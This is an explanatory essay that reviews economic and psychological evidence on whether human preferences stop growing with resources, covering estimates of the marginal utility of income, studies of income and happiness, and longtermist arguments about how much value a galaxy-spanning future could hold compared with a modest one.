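# Are human preferences satiable in resources and scale? The evidence

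## What does it mean for a preference to be satiable, and why does it matter?

A preference is satiable if a limited amount of resources meets it fully or almost fully, so that more adds little or nothing. A few litres of water satisfy a person's thirst for the day, and a lake would satisfy it no better. Other preferences have no obvious limit. Someone who wants as many people as possible to live happy lives can always find a use for another planet. Economists have long asked how the value of income falls as people get richer, philosophers ask how large a population should be, and in recent decades writers on the far future have asked similar questions about whole galaxies.

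In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) suggested that human values may be "resource-satiable". He contrasted them with theories such as hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by their total happiness, so that one more happy mind adds the same value whether 10 happy minds exist already or 10 billion. Bostrom took the idea that some human values are highly satiable from a 2010 manuscript by the researcher Carl Shulman. He attached a condition to it ("to the extent that"), and whether that condition holds is an empirical question.

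### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Utility measures how much a person prefers one outcome to another. We usually derive it from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B's utility is 70% of the way from C's to A's. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that this method fixes utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can therefore compare the gaps between outcomes, but we can't say that one outcome is twice as good as another without first choosing a zero point.

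Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit of a good adds. A good has diminishing marginal utility when each further unit adds less than the one before. This doesn't imply that enough of the good will eventually satisfy someone, though people often infer that it does. Suppose three people each start with an income of $10,000 a year and a utility of zero. The first gains one point for every extra $10,000. The second gains one point each time her income doubles, so each extra dollar adds less than the last, but her utility has no upper limit. Each doubling moves the third person half of the remaining distance to 10 points, which he can never pass.

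| Yearly income | Linear | Diminishing, no ceiling | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $40,000 | 3 | 2 | 7.5 |
| $80,000 | 7 | 3 | 8.75 |
| $10.24 million | 1,023 | 10 | 9.99 |
| about $10.5 billion | about 1 million | 20 | 9.99999 |

The second person has steeply diminishing returns and no ceiling: name any score and enough doublings will pass it. The third has a bounded preference, meaning that its total value can never exceed a fixed limit, and yet an extra dollar always does him a little good, so he is never completely satiated. He is almost satiated by $10 million, though, and that is enough to call his preference satiable. (How sharply real people's curves bend is the subject of the next section.)

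A preference can also be completely satiated. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an artificial mind that only wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. After the first press, it wants nothing more.

A ceiling can also be so far away that it makes no practical difference. The third person gets half of his 10 points from his first extra $10,000. Suppose he instead needed an extra $10 trillion to get halfway. His preference would still be bounded, and it would level off if he had the resources of a galaxy. But over any income he could hope to earn, his curve would be almost perfectly straight, and he would make the same choices as a person with linear preferences. Whether a preference is satiable in practice therefore depends on both how much it takes to get near the ceiling and how much is available.

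### More of what?

People who say they want "more" can mean at least three things, and the three respond to extra resources quite differently.

The simplest preference is for more goods for oneself. Shulman and Bostrom list several biological limits on it, including that people live only so long, feel only so much joy, and have only so many children. Boredom and tolerance also dull repeated pleasures. If these limits hold, wealth that is modest by cosmic standards would largely satisfy this preference. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) calculated that paying every living person a basic income of $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require the world economy to grow 50 to 75 times over, or about six doublings. They think such growth could "nearly max out" many values using a small fraction of output. They also think that personal power has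 rapidly diminishing returns, since most people would rather control their own life for certain than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. That seems right, but they treat it as obvious and cite no survey. The biological limits also might not last, because the technology that brings the wealth might extend lives and deepen pleasures.

People may also want a larger number of other people to live well. No biological limit applies to this want, because the extra value comes from extra people, not from anyone consuming more. Shulman and Bostrom credit the philosopher Derek Parfit with observing that there is no conceptual barrier to extreme population sizes. But whether the want is insatiable depends on how someone values numbers. On the total view, which judges a population by the sum of its members' wellbeing, adding a second galaxy with as many equally happy people doubles the value.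 On the average view, which judges it by their mean wellbeing, the second galaxy adds nothing. Ordinary people's stated views on ideal population size fit neither view neatly, as a later section reports.

The third want is for a larger share than one's rivals. Extra resources for everyone cannot satisfy this positional want, because rivals with a hundred galaxies each are still tied, just as they were with a hundred acres each. Shulman and Bostrom call pleasure drawn from status "structurally scarce". A positional want may look satiable in a small setting, where the richest man in the village may be content, and then return at full strength when the village joins a larger world. This want needs to be distinguished from the other two because any of the three could lead a billionaire to work hard for a second billion.

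### Choices, answers and satisfaction

Different kinds of evidence about wants can also conflict. A lawyer on $300,000 a year might give up her weekends to earn $400,000, yet tell a survey that $150,000 would be plenty for anyone. A year after the pay rise, she might report the same satisfaction with her life as before. Her choice suggests that she wants more, her survey answer suggests that her want was met long ago, and her unchanged satisfaction suggests that the extra money did not benefit her.

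None of these settles the matter alone. She gave up something real to make her choice, but she may have made it to outdo a colleague, or because she likes the work. She gave up nothing to answer the survey. Satisfaction scales typically run from 0 to 10, so a flat line near the top may reflect the scale's upper limit. Satisfaction also adapts to circumstances. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compare judgements about ideal societies to the hedonic treadmill, on which people reach what they longed for and then raise their expectations. They also worry about the reverse, that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be content with circumstances far short of what was possible. Their contentment would then be evidence only that the engineering had worked.

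Another candidate for what people "really" want is their reflective preferences, meaning what they would want after informed and careful thought. Nobody can observe these directly.

### The 50-50 test

Moorhouse and MacAskill define what it would mean for a vast future to be much better than a modest one. They set extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity at 0 on a utility scale, and the best feasible future at 1. The best feasible future is roughly one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. One future is more than twice as good as another if a gamble with equal chances of the first and extinction is better than having the second for certain.

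A 50% chance of future A and a 50% chance of zero is worth half of A. If someone prefers that gamble to a certain B, they value A at more than twice B. Varying the odds gives a more precise ratio. For example, someone indifferent between a certain B and an 80% chance of A values B at 0.8 of A.

The test's single number combines how much better a person thinks the larger future is with how willing they are to gamble to get it. Someone might sincerely believe that a civilisation of a billion worlds is a billion times better than one world, but never be willing to stake everyone's life on a coin toss. The test would score that person as seeing little extra value in the other worlds. That score is right for predicting which risks people would accept, but misleading about whether they think bigger is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their number is defined by a ranking of risky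 prospects, and that it excludes moral views on which some pairs of prospects cannot be compared.

### Common-sense utopia and 20 billion galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia is the standard description of the modest future in this debate. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, "all wonderfully happy", on Earth or beyond it if they choose. They can pick among many cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely and bargaining has replaced war. Nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. This civilisation does not spread much beyond the solar system.

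Most people would call that a great success. How close it comes to the best feasible future depends almost entirely on the shape of the value curve.

If value is linear in resources, twice the resources give twice the value at any scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, even an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would reach only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to excellent use. Common-sense utopia occupies about one star. If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, which is at the low end of the usual estimates, that is about one part in 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> of the total. Bostrom and colleagues use a smaller count of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> reachable stars, but common-sense utopia is still worth almost nothing by comparison on a linear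 view.

Under the 50-50 test, this implies choices that sound deranged. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On the linear view, the gamble is better, by a factor of roughly twenty quadrillion using the figures above.

The value of the same future could instead have a low ceiling, following the third person's curve from the income example with stars in place of dollars. We can set the curve so that common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use for bounded views in an illustration. Settling the rest of the Milky Way would then bring the value to within about three trillionths of 1, so settling the other 20 billion galaxies could add no more than that. Somebody with this curve should prefer a guaranteed common-sense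 utopia to any gamble that offers less than an 80% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise.

The result depends heavily on the details, as two intermediate cases show. If there is still a ceiling but the halfway point is 10<sup>21</sup> stars, common-sense utopia is worth only about one part in 10<sup>21</sup>, hardly better than on the linear view. Suppose instead that there is no ceiling and each doubling of the population counts equally, as with the second person's income. Growing from a village of 100 people to a hundred billion takes about 30 doublings, and spreading from one star to all of them takes about 71 more. If the village counts as zero, common-sense utopia is worth roughly 0.3. (The choice of zero is arbitrary and changes the answer, which is a real weakness of such curves.) Diminishing returns without a ceiling can thus leave a large part of the value beyond the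 solar system, though a much smaller share than on the linear view.

### Wide and narrow targets

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, and near-best if it is worth at least 90% as much. On a given moral view, the target is wide if many different futures count as mostly great, and narrow if few do. They treat the target as narrow if mostly-great futures would be very unlikely, say under 1%, in a world where humanity survives but people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes.

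Linear views set a narrow target. Civilisation has to use nearly all the reachable galaxies, and use them in nearly the best way, because, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, a few uses of resources probably yield far more value per unit than all the rest. If value has a low ceiling, scale can make up for inefficiency, but the target may still be narrow. If good and bad things count on separate bounded scales with equal weight, one star system's worth of misery could cancel most of the value of an otherwise splendid universe.

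How easily the future could come close to the best feasible one affects what is worth working on today. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia may be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best. Removing all the risk would then add 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1), while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. If a surviving future were instead worth 80% of the best, the low-ceiling figure, each would add 16%.

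Whether human preferences are satiable affects what an AI would aim at if it faithfully served them. If they are satiable, a small fraction of the reachable galaxies would be enough to satisfy them, so Bostrom infers that giving a superintelligent AI some concern for human values may matter more than making sure it cares about nothing else. If they are linear in resources, every galaxy used for something else is a loss.

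## How fast does the value of extra income fall?

Economists have measured people's desire for more money for themselves far more often than any other desire, partly because governments use the results. A new road that costs rich households $100 each and saves the same number of poor households $90 each loses money overall, but it may still do more good than harm if a dollar matters more to the poor. How much more it matters depends on how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. The British Treasury's guidance lets officials weight costs and benefits for this reason. The US government issued similar guidance in 2023 and revoked it in 2025, according to *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026).

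### The curve and its ceiling

Almost everyone who estimates the fall uses the same family of curves. If c is what a person consumes, their utility is

u(c) = (c<sup>1−η</sup> − 1) / (1 − η)

In this formula, η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility: when income rises by 1%, the value of the next dollar falls by about η%. An extra dollar adds c<sup>−η</sup> to utility. When η is 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of c replaces it. At η = 0 a dollar is worth the same at any income. At η = 1 its value is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone on $10,000 as to someone on $100,000. At η = 2 it is worth a hundred times as much. The three imaginary people in the previous section, whose incomes started at $10,000, had η values of 0, 1 and 2.

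The second of them had no ceiling and the third did, and the dividing line between them is η = 1. To see why, set present consumption at 1 and add up the value of every further dollar, without end. If η is above 1, the values shrink so fast that the endless sum is finite, namely 1/(η − 1). If η is 1 or less, the sum grows past any number. For η above 1 we can rescale the curve so that present consumption scores 0 and the ceiling is 1:

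u(c) = 1 − c<sup>1−η</sup>

The term c<sup>1−η</sup> is the share of all possible gains that is still out of reach, and it shrinks towards zero as c grows.

| Consumption, in multiples of today's | η = 1.26 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 1: doublings so far (no ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 29% | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 45% | 68% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | 10 |
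| 1 million | 97% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 19.9 |

At η = 1.26, each doubling of consumption adds only about a sixth less utility than the one before, so utility approaches its ceiling slowly. At η = 1, a person with a million times today's consumption would still gain as much from the next doubling as from the first.

All of this assumes that η is the same at every income. If η changes with income, whether there is a ceiling depends only on its value at extreme incomes. The person in the previous section who needed an extra $10 trillion to get halfway to their ceiling would have an η of practically zero at any income anybody has today. Someone else could have an η of 1.5 up to $1 million a year and 0.9 above that, and so have no ceiling.

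### Asking people how satisfied they are

The most direct way to estimate η is to ask people with different incomes how they feel. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) used six large surveys that recorded household income and asked people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 and provided about 212,000 usable observations. The German and British surveys questioned the same people year after year.

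Layard and colleagues converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10. They kept only people aged 30 to 55, because income in any one year is a fair guide to usual income at those ages, and adjusted for sex, age, education, marital status and employment. Then they tried values of η from 0 to 3 to find the one that best fitted the answers. They compared people only with others in the same country and year, so the result doesn't depend on whether Danes use the scale differently from Poles.

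The best-fitting value of η was between 1.19 and 1.34 in every survey. For all six together it was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. The estimates were nearly the same for men and women, and for younger and older people. The pooled estimate is the best single piece of evidence that η is above 1, but in four of the six surveys taken separately, the confidence interval includes 1.

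People might also squeeze their answers together near the top of a scale. In an older experiment, people who rated the lengths of noises from 1 to 7 did this, while people with an open-ended scale gave answers roughly proportional to the true lengths. If survey respondents do the same with happiness, the gains of the well-off look smaller than they are and the estimate of η is too high. Layard and colleagues found signs of this in the German data, where the gaps between people's actual and predicted answers were smaller among happier people. Correcting for it lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24.

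A bigger problem for anyone interested in satiation is whom they left out. They dropped the observations with the highest and lowest 5% of incomes, on the grounds that many were errors or temporary departures from usual income. In those tails they could see no clear relationship between income and happiness. That is a reasonable way to estimate the curve in the middle, but the excluded rich are the very people who could show whether the curve flattens. (Whether measured satisfaction ever stops rising is a separate dispute, and the next section takes it up.)

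### Watching how much people work

We can also estimate η from how people's working hours respond to wages. Suppose a woman's wage doubles and she keeps working the same hours. At η = 1, each dollar is worth half as much to her as before, so the pay for her last hour is worth the same and she has no reason to change her hours. At η = 2, each dollar is worth a quarter as much, so the pay for her last hour is worth half as much and she should work a good deal less. At η = 0.5, she should work more.

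*A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty 2006) turns this logic into a formula and applies it to 33 sets of estimates of how hours respond to wages and to unearned income. The estimates come from several kinds of study, including some of the long decline in working hours over the past century. The implied η averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78.

This method could underestimate η if spending makes work easier to bear, because even people with little use for more goods might then not cut their hours when wages rise. Chetty put a limit on this effect by looking at people who lost their jobs. Their spending fell by less than 10%, and other studies found that it didn't fall at all among those with savings, so work and spending can't depend on each other very much. Allowing for the largest plausible effect raised the average η to 0.97. η could exceed 2 only if higher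 wages cut working hours more sharply than any of the 33 studies found.

In Chetty's model, people work only for what they can buy. If someone stays late to outrank a colleague or because she enjoys the job, the model would overestimate how much she values extra consumption, which would push the estimate of η down. The estimates just below 1 are therefore weak evidence that there is no ceiling, but much better evidence against an η of 5 or 10.

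### Choices about risk

The same curvature should show up in choices about gambles, where economists call it relative risk aversion. If a coin toss would either double or cut your income for life, you would accept a cut of up to half at η = 1, a third at η = 2, and only about 7% at η = 10.

Estimates of η from real choices vary widely. Layard and colleagues mention one study of game-show contestants who behaved almost as if η were 0, and another of insurance customers who behaved as if it were above 10. The standard theory can explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds only if η is around 30 or more. At 30, you would refuse a coin toss that doubled your lifetime income if you won and cut it by 3% if you lost.

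To find out how much of this spread is real, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies. All the estimates use the consumption Euler equation, which describes someone who can't do better by shifting a dollar of spending from one year to another. Researchers fit the equation to data on spending and investment returns, and infer greater risk aversion when people demand more extra return for holding assets that lose value in bad times.

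The average of the 1,021 estimates was 23.4, but the median was 3.8. Studies in economics journals averaged 7.5 (median 1.3), and studies in finance journals, which concentrate on asset prices, averaged 45 (median 18).

Much of the excess comes from publication bias. Researchers who get a negative estimate of risk aversion know something has gone wrong, so they tend to drop it or try another specification. They have no equally clear rule for rejecting an estimate that is too high. The noisiest studies produce the most extreme estimates in both directions, so dropping the negative ones raises the average. Elminejad and colleagues tested for this bias and found that less precise studies did report higher values. They then estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. After this correction, the mean was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They concluded that publication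 bias had inflated the average about sevenfold in both fields.

For the threshold, the spread around the corrected economics figure matters more than the figure itself. Elminejad and colleagues corrected it in nine ways and got results from 0.37 to 1.17, five of them below 1 and four above. The lowest came from the technique that assumes least about how a study's precision relates to its result. They suggest this technique may be the best suited to the problem. It also gave a value below 1 for finance (0.63), whereas another technique gave 11. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), uses the same 1,021 estimates and also reports that publication bias inflates them.

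Some economists are trying to avoid assuming a fixed curve for the value of income. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) presents a method for estimating bounds on a person's risk aversion from their choices among assets that each pay out in only one possible state of the world. Unlike older methods of this type, the method doesn't require researchers to assume that risk aversion rises or falls with wealth.

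### Choices about time

Most estimates of η come from how people save. Someone whose marginal utility falls quickly wants to spend about the same amount every year, so they will put off little spending when the interest rate rises. If a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate makes spending grow a third of a percentage point faster, η is 3.

The broadest meta-analysis of estimates for Britain and the United States covers 158 studies, the great majority of them based on saving and spending over time. The weighted mean is 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. The estimates vary widely. Among those based on saving, 14% are negative, which would mean that people value extra money more as they get richer, and 26% are above 5. Studies since 2000 average 1.1, compared with 1.9 for older ones, but the gap is not statistically significant after controlling for other differences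 between the studies. The economists who pooled the estimates judged strong publication bias unlikely and did not correct for it.

Havranek had earlier pooled estimates of how strongly spending responds to interest rates and corrected them for bias. Elminejad and colleagues report that his best guess was a response of about a third, which corresponds to an η of 3. So the corrected evidence gives an η of about 1 for risk (in economics) and about 3 for time, although the simple formula has only one η for both.

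### Taxes and stated views about inequality

We can estimate η from tax schedules if we assume that a government sets its rates so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. Then η is ln(1 − marginal rate) divided by ln(1 − average rate). For a person who pays 20% of her income in tax and 30% on her next dollar, η is about 1.6. A flat tax gives exactly 1, and any schedule with a marginal rate above the average rate gives more than 1. Most countries tax the rich at higher rates, so this method would put η above 1 regardless of how much people benefit from extra money. Hammitt adds that governments may favour the poor for reasons other than the marginal utility of income, and also have to consider whether taxes discourage work. The estimates may therefore reflect political choices more than people's preferences.

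Economists also ask people directly about inequality. Some ask whether people would approve of taking money from a richer person if only part of it reached a poorer one. If the richer person has four times the other's income, taking $100 is worthwhile when at least $50 arrives if η = 0.5, and when at least $6.25 arrives if η = 2. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, report that such questions usually give values of η between 0.1 and 0.5. Others ask people to choose between whole societies, one richer on average and the other more equal, and get values from 1 to over 3.

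The low figures are hard to reconcile with the satisfaction surveys. If the value of a dollar falls at η = 1.26, anyone who cares equally about everyone's wellbeing should use the same figure to weight incomes, and anyone who also dislikes inequality should use a higher one. People who choose a much lower figure may be considering who earned the money, or may not have worked out how much it would help each person.

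In August 2025, Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults how important it is to raise somebody's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. With the importance of the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100, the median answer was 69 for the step from 6 to 7 and 49 for the step from 9 to 10, which corresponds to a curvature of 0.48. This measures how quickly the importance of extra wellbeing falls, on top of any fall in how much wellbeing extra income produces, so we can't compare it directly with the figures for income. The fifth of respondents who said the questions made no sense to them at all showed no aversion to inequality in their answers, while those who found the questions clear had a curvature of 0.6 or 0.7.

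The form of the question mattered even more. Layard and Oparina compared their results with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is given a value of 100, raising it from 8 to 10 has a value of more than 50 in the direct questions and between 2 and about 13 in the gambles.

### Why one number has to do three jobs

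The standard model in economics evaluates a gamble by adding the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. It evaluates a life by adding the utility of each year, and a society by adding the utility of each person. Economists usually use the same function u in all three sums, which keeps the mathematics simple. As a result, the same η has to describe how much people will pay to avoid a risk, to smooth out their spending and to even out incomes between strangers.

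There is no good reason to expect these to match. A retired teacher might turn down a coin toss that would either double her pension or cut it by 40%. Perhaps a doubled pension would add little to her life, or perhaps it would add a great deal but she hates uncertainty. We can't tell which from her refusal. Hammitt makes the general point that choices between gambles reveal how someone ranks them, and infinitely many scales of wellbeing fit the same ranking. He argues that saving has the same problem, because a person may just like steady spending. If he is right, it is a logical mistake to estimate η from insurance or saving and then use it to measure benefit, however good the data.

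The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler argue instead that utility derived from gambles should count as a measure of wellbeing. They must assume that people, when thinking clearly, are neutral about risks to their own wellbeing, so that they are reluctant to gamble with money only because each extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing. Hammitt treats this as an extra assumption that no observed choice can confirm.

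Which estimates are relevant to whether preferences are satiable depends on the kind of value we mean. Estimates from risky choices are the relevant ones for Moorhouse and MacAskill's 50-50 test, which counts dislike of risk as curvature. Satisfaction surveys are more relevant to how much better off extra money would make people, provided that people use the 0 to 10 scale evenly.

Even among risky choices, no single η fits all the evidence. Under the standard model, Chetty's limit of 2 applies to any gamble over wealth, but studies of insurance and share prices find much higher values. He takes this as evidence that the model does not explain many choices under uncertainty. People who pay heavily to insure against small losses probably have motives that no curve over lifetime wealth can describe.

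### Which side of 1?

Estimates of η fall on both sides of 1. Satisfaction surveys (1.26) and saving (1.6 or more) give values above 1, which imply a ceiling on the benefit of money. Working hours (0.71 to 0.97) and questions about transfers (0.1 to 0.5) give values below 1, and the corrected economics estimates of risk aversion include values on both sides. Willingness to pay for safety also suggests a value below 1. If a small reduction in the risk of death is worth the same to everyone in wellbeing, η equals the percentage by which people pay more for it when their income rises by 1%, which averages about 0.6 across estimates. The satisfaction surveys deserve the most weight because they come closest to measuring the benefit of money and their estimates agree with one another. An η slightly above 1 is therefore a reasonable guess, but a very uncertain one.

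Near the threshold of η = 1, a small error in η greatly changes the estimate of where satiation sets in. Getting halfway to the ceiling takes 2<sup>1/(η−1)</sup> times today's consumption, which is 4 times at η = 1.5, 14 times at η = 1.26, about 1,000 times at η = 1.1 and about a million times at η = 1.05. At η = 1.05, the ceiling would hardly affect anyone's choices.

The data also cover a narrow range of incomes. In a discussion published by Equitable Growth (2025), a research organisation in Washington, an economist lets income weights vary only between about $14,000 and $140,000 of household income, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85% of American households fall within that range, and he writes that academics know little about the value of income outside it. The range spans a little over three doublings of income, while reaching a thousand times present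 consumption would take about ten.

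## Does more money ever stop making people more satisfied?

Layard and colleagues excluded the richest 5% of their respondents from their estimate, but other researchers have looked for an income at which satisfaction stops rising.

### The $75,000 plateau

The most famous proposed stopping point is an income of $75,000 a year. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers that the polling company Gallup collected from Americans in 2008 and 2009. Gallup asked people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best) and say which step they stood on. It also asked yes-or-no questions about their mood the day before, such as whether they had smiled or laughed a lot.

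Ladder ratings kept rising with income. Households on $90,000 to $120,000 scored 0.23 steps higher than those on $60,000 to $90,000, and households on more than $120,000 scored another 0.23 steps higher. But the top two groups were about equally cheerful, worried, sad and stressed, so Kahneman and Deaton inferred that mood stops improving somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. The $75,000 figure is just the midpoint of that range.

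### Equal percentages, equal gains

The ladder answers are logarithmic in income, so equal percentage increases in income go with equal increases in satisfaction. A household on $60,000 is about as far above one on $20,000 on the ladder as a household on $180,000 is above one on $60,000. This is the η = 1 curve from the previous section. Layard and colleagues' best fit, η = 1.26, curves a little more.

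That curve has no upper limit, but people often mistake it for satiation because it looks almost flat at high incomes when plotted against dollars. Satisfaction doesn't grow in proportion to income, though. Going from $20,000 to $180,000 multiplies income by nine but adds only twice as much satisfaction as going from $20,000 to $60,000.

Before 2013, several economists thought that satisfaction stopped rising once a country could meet its people's basic needs, at an average income of somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000. Layard had suggested $15,000 and later $20,000. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested the idea on Gallup surveys from 155 countries, fitting separate slopes to countries below and above $15,000 per person. A doubling of income went with a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations on the satisfaction ladder among the poorer countries and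 about 0.47 among the richer ones. Moving the threshold to $8,000 or $25,000 didn't produce a plateau.

They then compared people within the 98 countries that had at least 200 respondents on each side of a household income of $15,000. The slope was steeper above that income in 61 countries and shallower in 37. A satiation point should have made it shallower in nearly all 98.

Stevenson and Wolfers had very few rich respondents, however. Their American poll recorded incomes up to an unusually high $500,000, and all eight respondents above that said they were "very happy" and "very satisfied".

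### A better measure of mood

In 2018, the psychologists Jebb, Tay, Diener and Oishi analysed Gallup data from around the world and reported turning points for both kinds of wellbeing. The turning point for life evaluation was $95,000, according to *Behavioral economics*, a paper on Chinese investors. This conflicts with the steady rise that others found in Gallup's ladder answers. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* (2023) reports an intermediate result, in which income contributes less to life evaluation as people get richer, but its contribution always stays above zero.

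Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used an app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments of the day how they felt right then. He collected about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average mood rose with the logarithm of income, and the slope was practically the same above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109).

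He suspected that the earlier plateaus came from the yes-or-no questions, which get the same answer from somebody who smiled a lot yesterday and somebody who had the best day of her life. In both plateau studies, more than 70% of answers from even the poorest group were at the top of the scale for positive feelings, as were well over 80% of answers from the richer groups. On his own scale, 5.5% of answers were at the top. This could explain the plateau in mood, but not the 2018 turning point for life evaluation, which people had rated in steps from 0 to 10.

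The sample has weaknesses. Its members were volunteers with a median age of 33, and only 1.2% of them (about 400 people) had incomes above $500,000. The comparisons also don't show that money causes the difference, since being cheerful may help people earn more. Lottery wins are better evidence of causation, and large ones do seem to make people happier.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people at the same rank of happiness within each income group, such as the median person on $50,000 and the median on $150,000. For the median person, happiness rose steadily with income. For the least happy 15%, it rose quickly up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. For the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

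Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that the Gallup questions had measured unhappiness. Most happy people gave the same answers to the questions about smiling and worry, so the questions couldn't rank them, just as a dementia test that most healthy people pass can't rank the healthy. The psychologist Ruben Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the three researchers took their $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data, and that their method allows happiness to jump suddenly at the threshold. If he is right, the exact income at which happiness stops rising for unhappy people is doubtful, but the overall rise is not.

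Even if happiness does stop rising with income for the unhappiest people, that wouldn't mean their preferences are satiated. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the miseries that remain above $100,000 may include heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. A grieving widower earning $300,000, for example, still wants something that money can't buy.

The effect of income is also small. The median person's mood differs by about 5 points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

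### The very rich

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two samples of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129, using a nearly identical question about happiness. The wealthy were substantially happier. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that, according to Killingsworth, both millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year.

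This is the only study here with more than a handful of very rich people, but it is weaker than his earlier work. He published it himself without peer review, as Xataka On's *To No One's Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does Indeed Bring Happiness* notes. It also combines separate surveys, and rich people who agree to answer questions about happiness may not be typical. It is decent evidence against a plateau at a few hundred thousand dollars, but weak evidence about the shape of the curve beyond that.

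### The Easterlin paradox

Comparing rich and poor people at one time doesn't show what happens when everybody gets richer together. In 1974, Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans' overall happiness had shown little net trend as the country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020) compared countries' long-run trends in happiness and GDP per person. Happiness had not risen significantly faster where the economy had grown faster, either in 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data or in 96 countries with an average of 14 years.

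If a country's economy grew one percentage point faster every year, average happiness would take an estimated 1,000 years to rise by one point based on the first dataset, or 500 years based on the second.

Those figures are less damning than they seem, because the logarithmic pattern also predicts a very slow rise. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, roughly quadrupling a household's income went with a rise of 0.64 steps on the ladder, so a whole step takes nearly nine times the income. With an extra percentage point of annual growth, a country would take about 220 years to become nine times richer than it would otherwise have been. Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates therefore imply that growth raises satisfaction by between a fifth and a half as much as the comparison between households predicts. That is a real gap, but it is hard to measure in the first dataset, which has about five surveys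 per country.

The result also depends on which countries are included. Easterlin and O'Connor exclude formerly communist countries whose happiness data begin only after their economies had collapsed, because rising happiness there partly reflects recovery. This is a sensible reason, but the relationship becomes significant when those countries are included. It also becomes significant in the second dataset, even without them, if the minimum length of a country's record drops from 12 years to 10. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that happiness and income rise and fall together over short periods, and that shorter records pick this up. They make the same objection to earlier work by Stevenson and Wolfers, who split long European records into ten-year pieces.

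*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) restates the paradox as the claim that faster long-run economic growth doesn't reliably go with a faster rise in happiness. Happiness can still rise for decades, and in most countries it has. The paper also rejects the logarithmic pattern as a description of change over time, because it implies that poor countries should gain the most from growth. Nigeria's GDP per person was below $1,000 in 1990 and had more than quintupled by 2012. The logarithmic pattern would have predicted a rise of about three-quarters of a point in average life satisfaction, but average life satisfaction fell.

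Single countries are weak evidence, however. O'Connor sets aside the rising satisfaction in South Africa and Russia because apartheid and communism ended there during the same period. Other changes can also hide a benefit from growth, and O'Connor notes that rising unemployment and welfare cuts may have done so in China. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, finds that mood improved along with GDP within countries over time. It does not claim that growth caused the improvement.

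Easterlin's own explanation is that people judge their income against other people's, so if everyone's income doubles, nobody feels better off. On this account, people want money largely to have more than others, and a flat trend in happiness would not mean that they had had enough.
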